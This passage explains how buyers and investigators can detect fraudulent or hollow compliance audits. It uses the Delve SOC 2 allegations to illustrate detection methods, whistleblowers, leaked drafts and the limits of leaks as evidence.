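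Buyers and accountants have their own reasons to ask questions. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable. Another Journal of Accountancy article warned accountants that their independence could be questioned if they agree to unrealistic deadlines, or if the platform that refers clients to them promises those clients favourable results.

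### What each method misses

| Method | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | Mass-produced reports | An invented report that someone wrote individually |
| Pass rates | Auditors who pass nearly everybody | A lenient auditor who fails a few applicants for show |
| Clustering at a limit | Readings adjusted to pass | Invented readings comfortably inside the limit |
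| Repeat examination | Tests that the first examiner skipped or made up | A flaw in a standard that both examiners use |
| Planted defects | Auditors who can't find known kinds of danger | Dangers that nobody thought to plant |
| Comparing certified and uncertified companies | Certificates unrelated to later conduct | Rare disasters, and the reason for any difference |
| Reading one report closely | Narrow scope, poor access and old results | A consistent, well-written lie |

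Comparing texts and repeating tests work mainly against counterfeit assurance. They do little to expose an honest audit of the wrong thing. Better ways to detect that are to plant the danger buyers care about in a system and see whether the audit finds it, or to check what certified companies do later. A company that controls its auditor can evade several methods at once by publishing only favourable reports, because the unpublished ones are left out of the comparison.

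None of the methods is designed to find out whether the company acted on a bad result. To learn that, someone has to compare the date and content of the finding with records of what the company did next. Those records are usually internal, and most of the people who have seen them are employees.

### Whistleblowers and leaks

The Delve accusations became public because a spreadsheet leaked and customers compared their experiences. The leak mattered because it contained drafts, which may show whether the conclusion came before the evidence. A buyer can't tell this from a finished report.

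A deception is more likely to come out when more people know about it. If 20 people know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a year, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. If fear of losing their jobs reduces each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18%. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because firing one person can silence a whole office and one person speaking up can encourage others. Laws that protect whistleblowers therefore help detect bad audits, even if they don't mention auditing.

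Leaks also have serious weaknesses as evidence. Whoever leaks documents chooses what to include, and readers may not know what that person stands to gain. The Delve spreadsheet dealt mainly with one audit firm's work, so it may not represent customers who used other auditors. According to DeepDelver, the drafts contained signatures and confidential diagrams of customers' systems. Publishing them could harm companies that had done nothing wrong.

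Outsiders can rely less on an anonymous source by checking the claims they can verify themselves. DeepDelver examined 322 public web pages on which Delve's SOC 2 customers listed their security controls, and reported that 321 showed the same 51 controls. Anyone with copies of the pages can repeat the count. Only the companies, the auditors or an investigator with access to their records could establish whether the companies had those controls and whether an auditor ever checked.
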